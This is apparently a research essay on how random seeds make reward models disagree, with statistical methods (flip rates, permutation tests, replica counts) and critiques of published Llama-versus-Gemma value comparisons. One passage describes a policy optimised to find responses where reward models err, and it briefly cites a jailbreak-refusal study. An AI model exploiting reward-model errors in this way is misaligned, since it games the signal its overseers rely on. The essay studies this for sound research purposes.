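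| Task and size | Error rate on held-out pairs | Flip rate, same pretraining seed | Flip rate, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 34.2% | 9.6% | 18.9% |
| TL;DR, large | 30.7% | 11.4% | 22.0% |
| TL;DR, XL | 28.6% | 14.1% | 21.9% |
| Helpfulness, base | 33.3% | 11.5% | 19.5% |
| Helpfulness, large | 31.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 30.8% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

The XL replicas on TL;DR disagree on about 14% of pairs, half their error rate of nearly 29%. Disagreement also does not track error across model sizes, since replicas with the same pretraining seed disagree more as the models grow larger and more accurate. Even reward models with different pretraining seeds disagree less often than they err.

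This test is not decisive because the error rate comes from pairs that people labelled, while the flip rate comes from pairs of responses that one policy wrote. If the policy's responses were closer in quality than the labelled ones, they would produce more flips, and the true gap between disagreement and error would be even wider. A proper test would measure the flip rate on the labelled pairs.

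Noisy labels are a likely reason for the gap. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, and every replica has learned to prefer A. The replicas never disagree with each other, but each contradicts the annotator 30% of the time. If the replicas were calibrated, 30% of them would prefer B, and the flip rate and error rate would both be 42%. Replicas that all learn the majority's choice are therefore more accurate than calibrated ones, and they disagree with each other much less often than they err. Jiang and colleagues worked with image labels, which people dispute far less often, and trained their networks until they made almost no errors on the training data.

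A low flip rate relative to error doesn't prove that the remaining flips are harmless. It also means that a team can't calculate the seed spread of its reward models from their accuracy, so the team has to train replicas to measure that spread.

### Why distribution shift changes the answer

The argument from image classifiers applies to new data that resembles the training data. Jordan's later version of the paper, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023), drops "harmless" from the title and describes two exceptions.

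Unstable fine-tuning is an exception. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Base and BERT-Large 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases and estimated how much accuracy would vary between runs on unlimited data of the same kind. The standard deviation was 0.21 percentage points for BERT-Base and 2.08 for BERT-Large, so some fine-tuned language models do differ in quality from seed to seed, even on data like their training data.

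The other exception occurs when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The estimated standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Errors on the sketches were no longer close to independent, so some networks were better at sketches in general. Jordan found the same pattern on two other shifted test sets and says the reason is unknown.

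The equality between disagreement and error also becomes less reliable when the test data differ from the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For pretrained networks, the equality held approximately except in three combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. The proof requires the networks to be calibrated on the test data. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) found that calibration was worse where networks disagreed more, and worse overall on shifted images. They also point out that the argument is circular in practice, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and with labels the error rate can be calculated directly.

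Reward models almost always face distribution shift, and optimisation makes it larger. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measured how disagreement between reward models relates to response quality, both on ordinary samples from a policy and on responses from a policy trained to make the models disagree. It compared two reward models that differed only in seed, and used the "gold" reward model that had created their preference labels as the true measure of quality. Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality on the ordinary samples (−0.05), but on the other responses the correlation was −0.70, so larger disagreements went with worse responses. One of the two reward models gave both sets of responses similar scores, so its scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

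Seed differences can therefore be nearly harmless on ordinary text and still indicate serious errors on text that an optimiser finds. The optimiser setting was deliberately extreme, since the policy was searching for disagreement, and most uses of a reward model probably fall between the two. Disagreement also can't reveal errors that every replica shares.

Audits of what reward models value often use prompts unlike the training data, such as a question about the greatest thing ever, answered in one word. The near-independence of errors on familiar data may not hold for such prompts, so a difference between two models there could reflect a broad tendency that came from the seed.

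### Evidence from newer models

The T5 models are small and old by current standards, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the five-by-five design on a current base model. In 2026, Afrin and Shihab still cited the T5 experiment for the finding that introducing diversity before fine-tuning helps more than introducing it during fine-tuning.

Newer studies only partly address how much the models disagree. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten output heads on one shared, frozen network. Melikidze and colleagues report benchmark scores for their five seeds, but not how often the models chose the same response.

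The figures of 14% and 22% therefore show what is possible, but they should not serve as the null baseline for a modern reward model. Current base models have seen far more text, which might make their features more alike across pretraining runs, but nobody has tested this for reward models. The fine-tuning half of the experiment is much easier to repeat than the pretraining half, because it needs only one downloaded base model, a few reward-model training runs and a set of responses for the replicas to rank. Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 of their pretrained T5 models, so other researchers can study the effect of pretraining seeds at those sizes without pretraining their own.

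## Testing a difference between reward models against the seed spread

In the opening example, five replicas built on base model P preferred the cautious response on 55%, 57%, 59%, 62% and 66% of 200 prompts. The team had only one reward model built on base model Q, which scored 54%. Suppose the team now trains four more on Q and gets 48%, 50%, 52% and 56%. The averages are 59.8% for P and 52.0% for Q, a gap of 7.8 points. With five results for each base model, the team can test whether seed variation alone could have produced that gap.

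### The procedure

1. State the claim. A claim about two released checkpoints needs new fine-tuning seeds, while a claim about two architectures also needs new pretraining seeds.
2. Choose the statistic, the prompts and the rule for excluding failed runs before looking at any results. The statistic can be one number per model, such as the share of cautious choices, or one number per pair of models, such as the flip rate.
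3. Train replicas in every arm, preferably the same number in each.
4. Calculate the difference between the arms and compare it with the differences within them.
5. Reassign the arm labels among the models in every possible way, recalculating the gap each time. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the real one, that give a gap at least as large as the real one.

Training the replicas takes the most compute, but no other method of finding comparably accurate models yet works for every kind of model and dataset, as Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) note in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*.

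There are 252 ways to give five of the ten models in the example the label P. If the base model had no effect on caution, the real assignment would be no more likely than any other to produce a large gap. Only four of the 252 produce a gap of 7.8 points or more: the real one, the one that swaps the 55% and 56% models, and the two that reverse every label in these. The p-value is 4/252, or 0.016, so the seed is unlikely to explain the gap.

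The test has to reassign labels to whole models, not to individual prompts. Suppose the team had compared one model from each arm, at 62% and 54%, on 2,000 prompts and treated every prompt as a separate observation. The standard error would be about 1.6 points and the p-value below one in a million. The same test would also find a highly significant difference between the replicas of P at 66% and 55%, which differ only in seed. A test over prompts shows whether two particular models differ, and two replicas nearly always do.

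For a statistic such as the flip rate, ten models form 45 pairs, 20 within arms and 25 between them. The pairs are not independent, because each model belongs to nine of them, so the team should still permute the models and then recalculate the rates. The natural statistic is the average flip rate between arms minus the average within arms. Suppose that a replica from one arm ranks response A above response B with probability p, and a replica from the other arm does so with probability q. Two replicas from different arms conflict with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two from the same arm conflict with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which averages p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) over the two arms. Subtracting this average leaves

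(p − q)².

The excess flip rate is therefore the average squared difference between the arms' probabilities. The XL reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on TL;DR had flip rates of 21.9% between models with different pretraining seeds and 14.1% between models with the same one. The excess of 7.8 percentage points corresponds to a typical difference of 28 points in the probability of preferring a given summary.

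### Why more prompts cannot replace replicas

The average of a statistic over several replicas and prompts is uncertain for two reasons. Other seeds would have given different models, and other prompts would have given different results. If both are random samples, the standard error (SE) of the average is approximately

SE² = seed variance / replicas + prompt variance / prompts.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) proves that the error splits in this way, with a remainder that becomes negligible as both numbers grow. The number of prompts appears only in the prompt term, so adding prompts cannot reduce the error from seeds. The table assumes a standard deviation of 4 points between replicas and 40 points between prompts.

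| Replicas | Prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.0 |

Training four more replicas helps more than multiplying the number of prompts by 100. When both arms use the same prompts, the prompt term for the gap is often smaller, because a prompt that favours caution tends to raise both arms' figures. The seed term is then an even larger share of the total.

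Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, report a case in which the seed contributed more error than the choice of test questions. They fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and compared several datasets and training recipes on a 1,000-question test. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate the sampling error for a test of this size at ±3.4 points and describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.7 points. A single run would then have a total standard error of 4.7 points, which would fall only to 4.4 with unlimited questions.

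The low score came mostly from the logic questions, where the three seeds scored 56.2, 35.6 and 54.0. The second seed also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Other measurements varied little. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words. Accuracy therefore varied too much across seeds to be useful for comparing recipes, but the language of the reasoning did not have this problem.

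A pilot experiment by Afrin and Shihab applies the same principle to the choice of sample size. They selected prompts for direct preference optimisation either at random or by picking those on which several evaluators disagreed most. They trained a small language model both ways under each of three seeds and scored the results on 120 held-out prompts. Because all 120 prompts test the same trained models, Afrin and Shihab treat them as repeated measurements and the seeds as the experimental units, which gives a sample size of three.

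The differences in favour of selecting by disagreement were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The exact test for paired data considers every combination of signs for these differences, which gives eight possibilities. The observed differences are all positive, and only the all-negative combination is as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25, the lowest possible with three pairs.

### How many replicas a test needs

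When the arms are unpaired and each has n replicas, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n models from 2n.

| Replicas per arm | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

With one model per arm, no test is possible, because exchanging the labels leaves the size of the gap unchanged. With three per arm, the test cannot reach the usual 0.05 level even if every model in one arm scores higher than every model in the other. With four, it can reach that level only if the real assignment gives the largest gap. With five, it can do so even if the arms overlap somewhat, as in the caution example.

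Sometimes one arm contains a single released model that nobody outside the developer can retrain. If the other arm has k replicas, there are k + 1 possible assignments, so a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 replicas. Even a significant result would show only that this model is unusual compared with the replicas. Sellam and colleagues recommend reporting where a lone baseline falls within the distribution of the other arm, but warn that this does not show how much the baseline itself would vary.

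Reaching a low p-value is possible with four or five replicas, but it is likely only if the true gap is large compared with the seed spread. For a 90% chance of detecting a true gap Δ at the 5% level, when both arms have a seed standard deviation σ, the number of replicas per arm is approximately

n = 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²,

where 3.24 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 1.28, for the 90% chance. The formula treats σ as known. A team that estimates σ from its own replicas needs about one more per arm, which the table includes.

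| True gap in seed standard deviations | Replicas per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 85 |
| 1 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the formula without the extra replica and found that they would need about 11 seeds per arm to detect the largest effect they had observed, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Both were beyond their budget. Reward models usually take less compute to train than these language models, which had up to 36 billion parameters, so seven or even eleven replicas per arm may be feasible for reward models of moderate size. Most teams will still be unable to detect gaps smaller than one seed standard deviation.

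By pooling the runs they already had, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found one accuracy effect that exceeded the noise. Six models trained only on examples with reasoning averaged 73.6, and nine that were also trained on ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. The exact permutation p-value was 0.0008, or about four of the 5,005 ways to choose six models from fifteen. However, the models were trained on different versions of the data, which were not balanced between the two groups. Permuting labels only among models with the same version left 16 possible assignments. The actual assignment ranked second, for a p-value of 0.125, and the lowest possible p-value was 0.0625. A permutation test treats all the models as interchangeable, so anything else that differs between the groups can produce a low p-value. A team that plans its runs in advance can avoid this by keeping everything else the same in both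 groups.

### Comparing one model with one other

Many published comparisons contain only one model per arm, and a reader can't add replicas. If someone else has measured the seed spread of the same statistic, it can serve as a rough substitute. The difference between two replicas has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of one replica. For a normal distribution, chance alone will therefore produce a gap of more than

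1.96 × √2 × SD

in 5% of comparisons. The table applies this formula to the RewardBench 2 standard deviations that Melikidze and colleagues measured with five seeds.

| Score | Standard deviation | Threshold using 1.96 | Threshold using 2.776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.011 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Factuality | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Focus | 0.029 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Math | 0.030 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
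| Precise instruction following | 0.031 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Safety | 0.036 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Ties | 0.072 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Because five runs give only an estimate of the standard deviation, the last column replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. This makes every threshold 42% larger. With five seeds and normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. For Safety, it runs from 0.02 to 0.10, so a threshold calculated from the true value could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.29. The interval is much wider with three seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points around their estimate of 4.4.

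If the true gap between two reward models equals the threshold, the observed gap would exceed it only about half the time, so an observed gap below the threshold is weak evidence that the models are alike.

The thresholds can be applied to results from *RewardBench 2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark. It trained 120 reward models and lists the best one for each combination of base model and preference data. Five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are listed with both the Tulu data (about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o) and the Skywork data (80,000 pairs selected from existing collections). On Factuality, the Tulu data gave scores 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on all five base models, exceeding even the wider threshold of 7 points. On Safety, the Skywork data gave scores 5.2 to 9.1 points higher, and none of these gaps reaches 10.

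The five Safety gaps are more convincing together, though, than any one of them is alone. They average 6.8 points. If seeds alone had produced them, the average would have a standard error of 3.6 × √2 / √5, or 2.3 points, so 6.8 is about three standard errors from zero. It also exceeds the wider limit of 2.776 standard errors, or 6.3 points. Repeating a comparison on several base models can therefore partly substitute for replicas when the claim is about data.

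The best reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 11 points higher on Ties than the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but two reward models that differ only in random seed could easily be that far apart.

These thresholds may be too low or too high here because they come from a different training recipe, in which Melikidze and colleagues trained adapters on a single base model. *RewardBench 2* also reports the best result across settings and seeds, which favours the base models with the most runs. The number of runs may differ between entries, since the project did most of its early tuning on one base model.

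### Nested replicas and the Multi-Bootstrap

The earlier formula for claims about architectures assumed one pretraining run per arm. If an arm instead contains a pretraining runs, each with b reward models built on it, the standard error of the arm's average is given by

SE² = σ_pre² / a + σ_ft² / (a × b).

Suppose that the standard deviations from pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, σ_pre and σ_ft, are 3 and 2 points.

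| Pretraining runs | Reward models on each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.8 |

Two reward models built on separate pretraining runs give a smaller error than a hundred built on the same run. If checkpoints with different pretraining seeds are already available, each new reward model should start from an unused one. The team needs more than one reward model on some checkpoints only if it wants to estimate the two standard deviations separately.

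The permutation test has to reassign each pretraining run between arms together with all the reward models built on it, because reward models that share a run are not interchangeable with the rest. With two pretraining runs in each arm, the smallest possible p-value is 0.33, no matter how many reward models are built on each run.

Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap for nested designs of this kind. They pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds and released all the results. Their method first averages the fine-tuning runs for each pretraining seed. It then resamples the pretraining seeds and the test examples with replacement, keeping each set at its original size, and recalculates the statistic. After about a thousand repetitions, the spread of the statistic estimates the uncertainty from seeds and examples together. The share of repetitions in which the gap has the opposite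 sign serves as a one-sided p-value.

Sellam and colleagues' main example is gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was similar across pretraining seeds, at 62.6% ± 1.2, but measured bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. They tried to reduce the bias with text in which they had swapped the gendered pronouns, either by continuing to pretrain each existing model on it or by pretraining new models on it from scratch. Average bias was 0.256 with continued pretraining and 0.192 with pretraining from scratch.

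| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds only | 0.005 |
| Test examples (60 occupations) only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds made the difference look reliable, but it treated the 60 occupations in the test as the only ones that mattered. A permutation test over models has the same limitation. It can show that two groups of reward models differ on the 200 prompts the team used, but not that they would differ on another 200 prompts about caution. To support a claim about caution in general, the team would need to test enough models on enough prompts.

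Pairing can make the comparison more sensitive. Sellam and colleagues resampled each model with continued pretraining together with the original version built from the same checkpoint. The average bias fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), although the ranges of the two groups overlapped. A team that compares two preference datasets can also pair its models by training on both datasets from each of several checkpoints. However, the exact paired test needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 0.05 level, a limit that Afrin and Shihab ran into, while an unpaired test can reach it with four models per arm.

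The Multi-Bootstrap has no such floor, but it understates uncertainty with small samples. Resampling n seeds underestimates the seed variance of an average by a factor of (n − 1)/n, a shortfall of 4% with 25 seeds, 20% with five and a third with three. The proof that the method works also assumes large numbers of seeds and examples. For three to six replicas per arm, the permutation test is safer.

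### Testing many values at once

Audits of reward models often examine many values or words. If a team runs independent tests on 20 values for two arms that do not really differ, the chance that at least one test gives a p-value below 0.05 is 64%. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each value needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. This requires at least six replicas per arm, because the smallest possible p-value with five is 0.008.

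When there are few replicas, a better method uses the permutations themselves. For every assignment of labels, the team calculates the gap on all 20 values, divides each gap by its standard error and records the largest result, ignoring signs. Each value's corrected p-value is the share of assignments whose largest result is at least as large as that value's result under the real labels. Because this tests the whole list at once, five replicas per arm can still give a p-value of 0.008. The method also accounts for related values. If every replica that scores "freedom" highly also scores "liberty" highly, testing both words adds little more risk of a false finding than testing one.

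The team can also limit the expected share of false findings among those it reports, instead of the chance of any false finding. The usual procedure sorts the p-values and accepts the k smallest if the largest of them is at most 0.05 × k / 20. With five replicas per arm, one p-value at the 0.008 minimum is not enough, but four are, since 0.05 × 4 / 20 is 0.01.

None of these corrections covers values that the team chose after looking at the results. If the team searches 128,000 one-word answers for the ten on which two base models differ most, it will find large gaps, but the same search would also find large gaps between two sets of replicas of the same base model. The team can instead choose the words using some of its replicas and test them on the others.

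### Showing that two arms are alike

A claim that two arms behave the same way needs its own test. In the pilot by Afrin and Shihab, the average difference was estimated at 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the data are compatible with no benefit, a small harm or a benefit three times the estimate. Afrin and Shihab point out that to claim equivalence, researchers need to set the smallest effect of interest in advance and show that the whole interval lies within that margin on either side of zero.

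Suppose a team wants to show that replacing human labels with AI labels changes caution by less than 3 points. It trains five replicas on each dataset and finds a gap of 0.5 points with a seed standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the gap is 2 × √(2/5), or 1.3 points. An equivalence test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval because it tests each side of the margin separately. The interval runs from −1.9 to 2.9 points, just inside the 3-point margin. With a seed standard deviation of 4, it would run from −4.2 to 5.2 points, and the team could claim neither a difference nor equivalence. Showing that a gap is smaller than 3 points takes about as many replicas as detecting a gap of 3 points.

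### Arms with unequal spread

Replicas built on one base model may vary more than replicas built on another. This matters most when the arms also differ in size. Suppose that ten replicas in one arm have a standard deviation of 1 point and three in the other have a standard deviation of 5. A test that pools the two spreads gives the gap a standard error of 1.5 points, because the ten consistent replicas dominate the pooled figure. Calculating each arm's contribution separately, as

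√(s₁² / n₁ + s₂² / n₂),

gives 2.9 points. The pooled test would therefore make the gap look almost twice as reliable as it is. With equal numbers of replicas, the two formulas give the same standard error.

A permutation test does not remove the problem, because it tests whether the two arms have the same distribution, not only the same average. A low p-value could reflect a difference in spread. Dividing the gap by the separate standard error in every assignment reduces this risk. For flip rates, subtracting the within-arm average cancels unequal spreads if the team first averages the pairs within each arm and then weights the arms equally.

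A difference in spread can itself be a finding, since a developer would want to know that one dataset gives less predictable reward models. But it is hard to establish. With five replicas per arm, one arm's standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard test.

### What a baseline can reveal

A seed baseline can change how a difference between models should be interpreted. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how much attention language models pay to each part of a document and correlated these patterns between models. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on. Models with the same architecture from different laboratories correlated at 0.79 on average, while pairs that differed only in pretraining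 seed correlated at 0.82. A new seed alone therefore seems to produce most of the disagreement found between laboratories, which a reader without the baseline might attribute entirely to different data and training methods.

The researchers caution that the two levels are not directly comparable. They scored the seed pairs on longer text, with a median of about 5,700 characters compared with 4,800. The seed pairs also come from small models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the smallest agree least. At 410 million, two seeds agreed at 0.90. The seed accounts for about 85% of the shortfall from perfect agreement between models from different laboratories if the baseline is 0.82, but only about half if it is 0.90. The models from different laboratories were mostly larger, so 0.90 may be the fairer baseline. This difference in size probably also explains why models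 from one family at different sizes agreed at 0.89, more than models of the same size that differed only in seed. A seed baseline for reward models should therefore match the compared models in size and use the same prompts.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared models of a single size. Refusal rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between models that differed only in post-training seed, 0.811 when the pretraining seed also differed, and 0.779 when the pretraining data differed too.

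## Judging published claims that reward models differ by base model or data

Published comparisons of reward models without seed replicas can support a claim about base models or data if the same difference recurs in many separately trained models, but they can't show how large the difference is in any one setting. Two studies led by Brian Christian compare reward models built on Llama and Gemma, and include claims about both the direction and the size of the difference.

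### Ten reward models and every one-word answer

For the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues chose nine reward models from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard and added the highest-ranked one with 2 billion parameters. Four of the ten use Gemma 2 as their base model and six use versions of Llama 3.

Even models from one developer ranked the answers very differently. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the developer's small Gemma model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "felicity" and "wonder", while the small Llama model ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model's lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code.

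The top of such a list is also the part that a new seed changes most easily. T5 replicas that shared a pretraining run picked different summaries more than half the time, even with only 64 to choose from. Christian and colleagues also had the ten models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts taken from a website where visitors vote between pairs of them. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another chose "Gödel, Escher, Bach". Retraining either of those two models with a new seed might have changed its top choice.

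Over the whole list, pairs of models had an average Kendall correlation of 0.55, which means they ordered about 22.5% of item pairs differently on average. T5 reward models that differed only by chance conflicted on 14% to 22% of pairs of summaries. These figures are only loosely comparable. Two summaries of one post are much closer in quality than "Gravity" and "The Holocaust", so replicas would probably conflict less often on this list. Without replicas of the ten models, nobody knows how much of their disagreement comes from seeds.

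Findings that all ten models share are safer, because separate seeds are unlikely to have produced the same tendency ten times. On a prompt about the best thing ever, for example, every model gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. After the researchers allowed for the words' emotional tone, however, the effect was significant in only two models on this prompt and in eight on a prompt about the worst thing ever.

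### Where the 27% comes from

Christian and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models, which form 45 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the correlation between the two models' rankings of one-word answers, then tested whether pairs with the same base model were more alike. The R² was 0.27, so whether two models share a base model accounts for 27% of the variance in how similar their rankings are. The other 73% covers everything else that differs between pairs, including developer, size, data and seed. The R² does not measure how much of a reward model's values come from its base.

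The regression's published p-value is below 0.001, but the regression treats the pairs as independent observations, although each model belongs to nine of them. A test that shuffles the Gemma labels among models can't give a p-value below 1/210, or about 0.005, because there are only 210 ways to choose which four of the ten models carry the label.

Base model also overlaps with size and leaderboard rank. Three of the Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, while all six Llama models have 3 or 8 billion and ranked between 10th and 20th. In a regression that included base model, developer, size and rank, rank had a p-value below 0.0001, while base model reached only p < 0.10. A stepwise procedure kept both, with a coefficient of 0.69 for rank and 0.05 for base model. Two of the Gemma models are also successive versions of one Skywork model, so they would probably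 resemble each other even if base models made no difference.

Replicas would provide a baseline for these correlations. If replicas of one model had a correlation of 0.95 with each other, the seed would explain little of the variation among the ten models. If they had a correlation of 0.7, much of the apparent difference between developers or base models could be chance.

### Agency and communion

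The 2026 study tests a narrower idea, based on psychologists' distinction between agency, which concerns individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). Christian and colleagues took 263 agency and communion words from a validated dictionary and had the same ten reward models score them as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst.

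On the positive prompts, Llama models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 in Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the within-group standard deviation. The models also differed in their highest-scoring answers, which matter most in reinforcement learning. The top ten included an average of 2.3 agency words for the Llama models and none for the Gemma models.

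The reversal shows that the models respond to the meaning of the question, but it is weak evidence against a seed effect. A seed that made one model score "love" unusually high as the greatest thing could also make it score "love" low as the worst thing. Results for a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less consistent. Llama models ranked words about authority higher on both positive and negative prompts, which looks more like a general bias toward those words than a value.

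### What the significance tests counted

Christian and colleagues used permutation tests but do not say whether they shuffled models or prompts. With four Gemma and six Llama models, the smallest two-sided p-value that shuffling models can give is 2/210, or 0.0095. They report several p-values below 0.001 and set a corrected significance threshold of 0.00125, so the units they shuffled can't have been the ten models alone.

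The effect size suggests that the significance test used combinations of prompt and model as its units. Each half of the experiment has 27 prompts and ten models, which gives 270 combinations, 108 for Gemma and 162 for Llama. If these were independent, a d of 0.40 would give a t statistic of 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.001, in line with the reported p < 0.01. If the units were the ten models instead, the same d would give a t statistic of 0.6 and a p-value of about 0.55.

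The 270 combinations are not independent, because one model's answers to "the greatest thing ever" and "the best thing ever" are bound to be similar. If half of the variance lies between models, 27 prompts provide about as much information about a model as two independent prompts would. The study's main analysis groups the data by model, but if the grouping only allows the average rank to vary between models, it doesn't account for differences in how strongly each model favors agency words, which the seed could affect.

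The difference might still be significant in a test over models. Averaging over prompts removes the variation between prompts, so d could be much larger for model averages than for single combinations. For a t-test comparing four models with six to be significant, d would have to reach about 1.5. The code and data are public, so a reader could run this test without training any models.

Such a test would still assume that the ten models are independent draws, which is doubtful. The paper lists each model's developer and base model, but it doesn't report whether any reward model started from another's weights. If one did, the two would share much of their training, including its random effects. Three developers supplied eight of the ten models. Shuffling the Gemma and Llama labels only among models from the same developer leaves 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 assignments, and the smallest possible p-value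 rises to 0.056.

The 2026 study also tested the contrast between "love" and "freedom" on the same ten models in which the 2025 study had found it, using more prompts and words. The new prompts guard against a result that depends on accidents of wording, but a difference that arose by chance in training would reappear in any test of the same weights.

### The same split in the base models

Evidence from the base models avoids this problem. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the 54 prompts. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions. The published test has 208 degrees of freedom, which matches 54 prompts × 2 models × 2 word categories, minus the eight group averages, so its units are prompts. Those are the right units for a claim about these two checkpoints,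 because the claim is only about how fixed models respond to other prompts of this kind.

For the wider claim about families, the researchers compared three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each possible answer by

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the answer and q is Llama's. The first factor keeps rare tokens, which neither model would produce, from dominating the list. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of a Gemma and a Llama model.

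The 21 pairs come from only ten models, so they are not 21 separate confirmations. Three models can be chosen from ten in 120 ways, so a perfect split between three models and the other seven has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. The comparison also covers just two words and one prompt. But the idea was formed without using most of these models, and a model of a different size normally needs its own pretraining run. The difference has therefore kept the same direction across something close to a change of pretraining seed, unless the developers derived some sizes from others.

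The gap between the two words almost always grew with model size, which may partly reflect larger models' greater confidence. Against Llama 3.2 3B, the score for "Freedom" rises from 0.50 with the smallest Gemma model to 1.29 with the largest. Llama's probability is the same in both comparisons, so the larger Gemma model must give "Freedom" a lower probability. This would happen if the larger model concentrated its probability on fewer words, even if both Gemma models ranked the words in the same order.

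### One training run in each cell

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings, which removes the differences in developer and recipe that complicate comparisons of released models. They used either about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback, a separate collection. They fixed the random seeds for reproducibility and trained one reward model for each combination of base model and data.

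In the Skywork runs, the Llama model again ranked agency words higher and the Gemma model ranked communion words higher. The gap was widest at the first saved checkpoint, after 1,000 updates. It narrowed until about a third of the way through the 9,578 updates, then persisted. With Unified Feedback, more data made the final gap smaller. The researchers estimate that closing it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and conclude that the source of the data makes little difference.

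Apart from the note about fixed seeds, their paper mentions seeds only to contrast the result with idiosyncratic preferences that might vary with the seed. It argues that the base model's effect is systematic because it recurs across versions, sizes, datasets and amounts of data. This is a good argument about the direction of the effect. If the seed decided which family favours agency words, the direction should vary between comparisons, and it doesn't. The argument doesn't extend to the size of the gap in one cell of the experiment.

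| Claim | Training runs behind it | What seed replicas would add |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models favour agency words more than Gemma models do | Ten released reward models, ten base models and the researchers' own pairs | Little, because the direction recurs |
| A certain gap remains after 77,000 Skywork pairs | One reward model per base | The uncertainty of the gap |
| The source of the data makes little difference | One reward model per base and dataset | The margin within which the sources are alike |
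| About 100,000 pairs close the gap | One reward model per base at each of four sizes | The range of sizes at which the gap could close |

Suppose the true gap, measured in ranks, falls from 20 to 15, 10 and 5 as the data doubles from 13,000 pairs to 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000, and each reward model's lean has a seed standard deviation of 4 ranks. The measured gap between two single models then has a standard deviation of 5.7 ranks, which is more than the effect of doubling the data. At 106,000 pairs, the gap would vanish or reverse in about one repeat in five, and in another one in five it would be at least 10, the true gap at 53,000. The real seed spread may be smaller, but the study didn't measure it. Because every run makes two passes over its data, models trained on more pairs also get more updates, about 13,000 for the largest dataset compared with 1,600 for the smallest, and the gap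 may depend on the number of updates as much as on the number of pairs.

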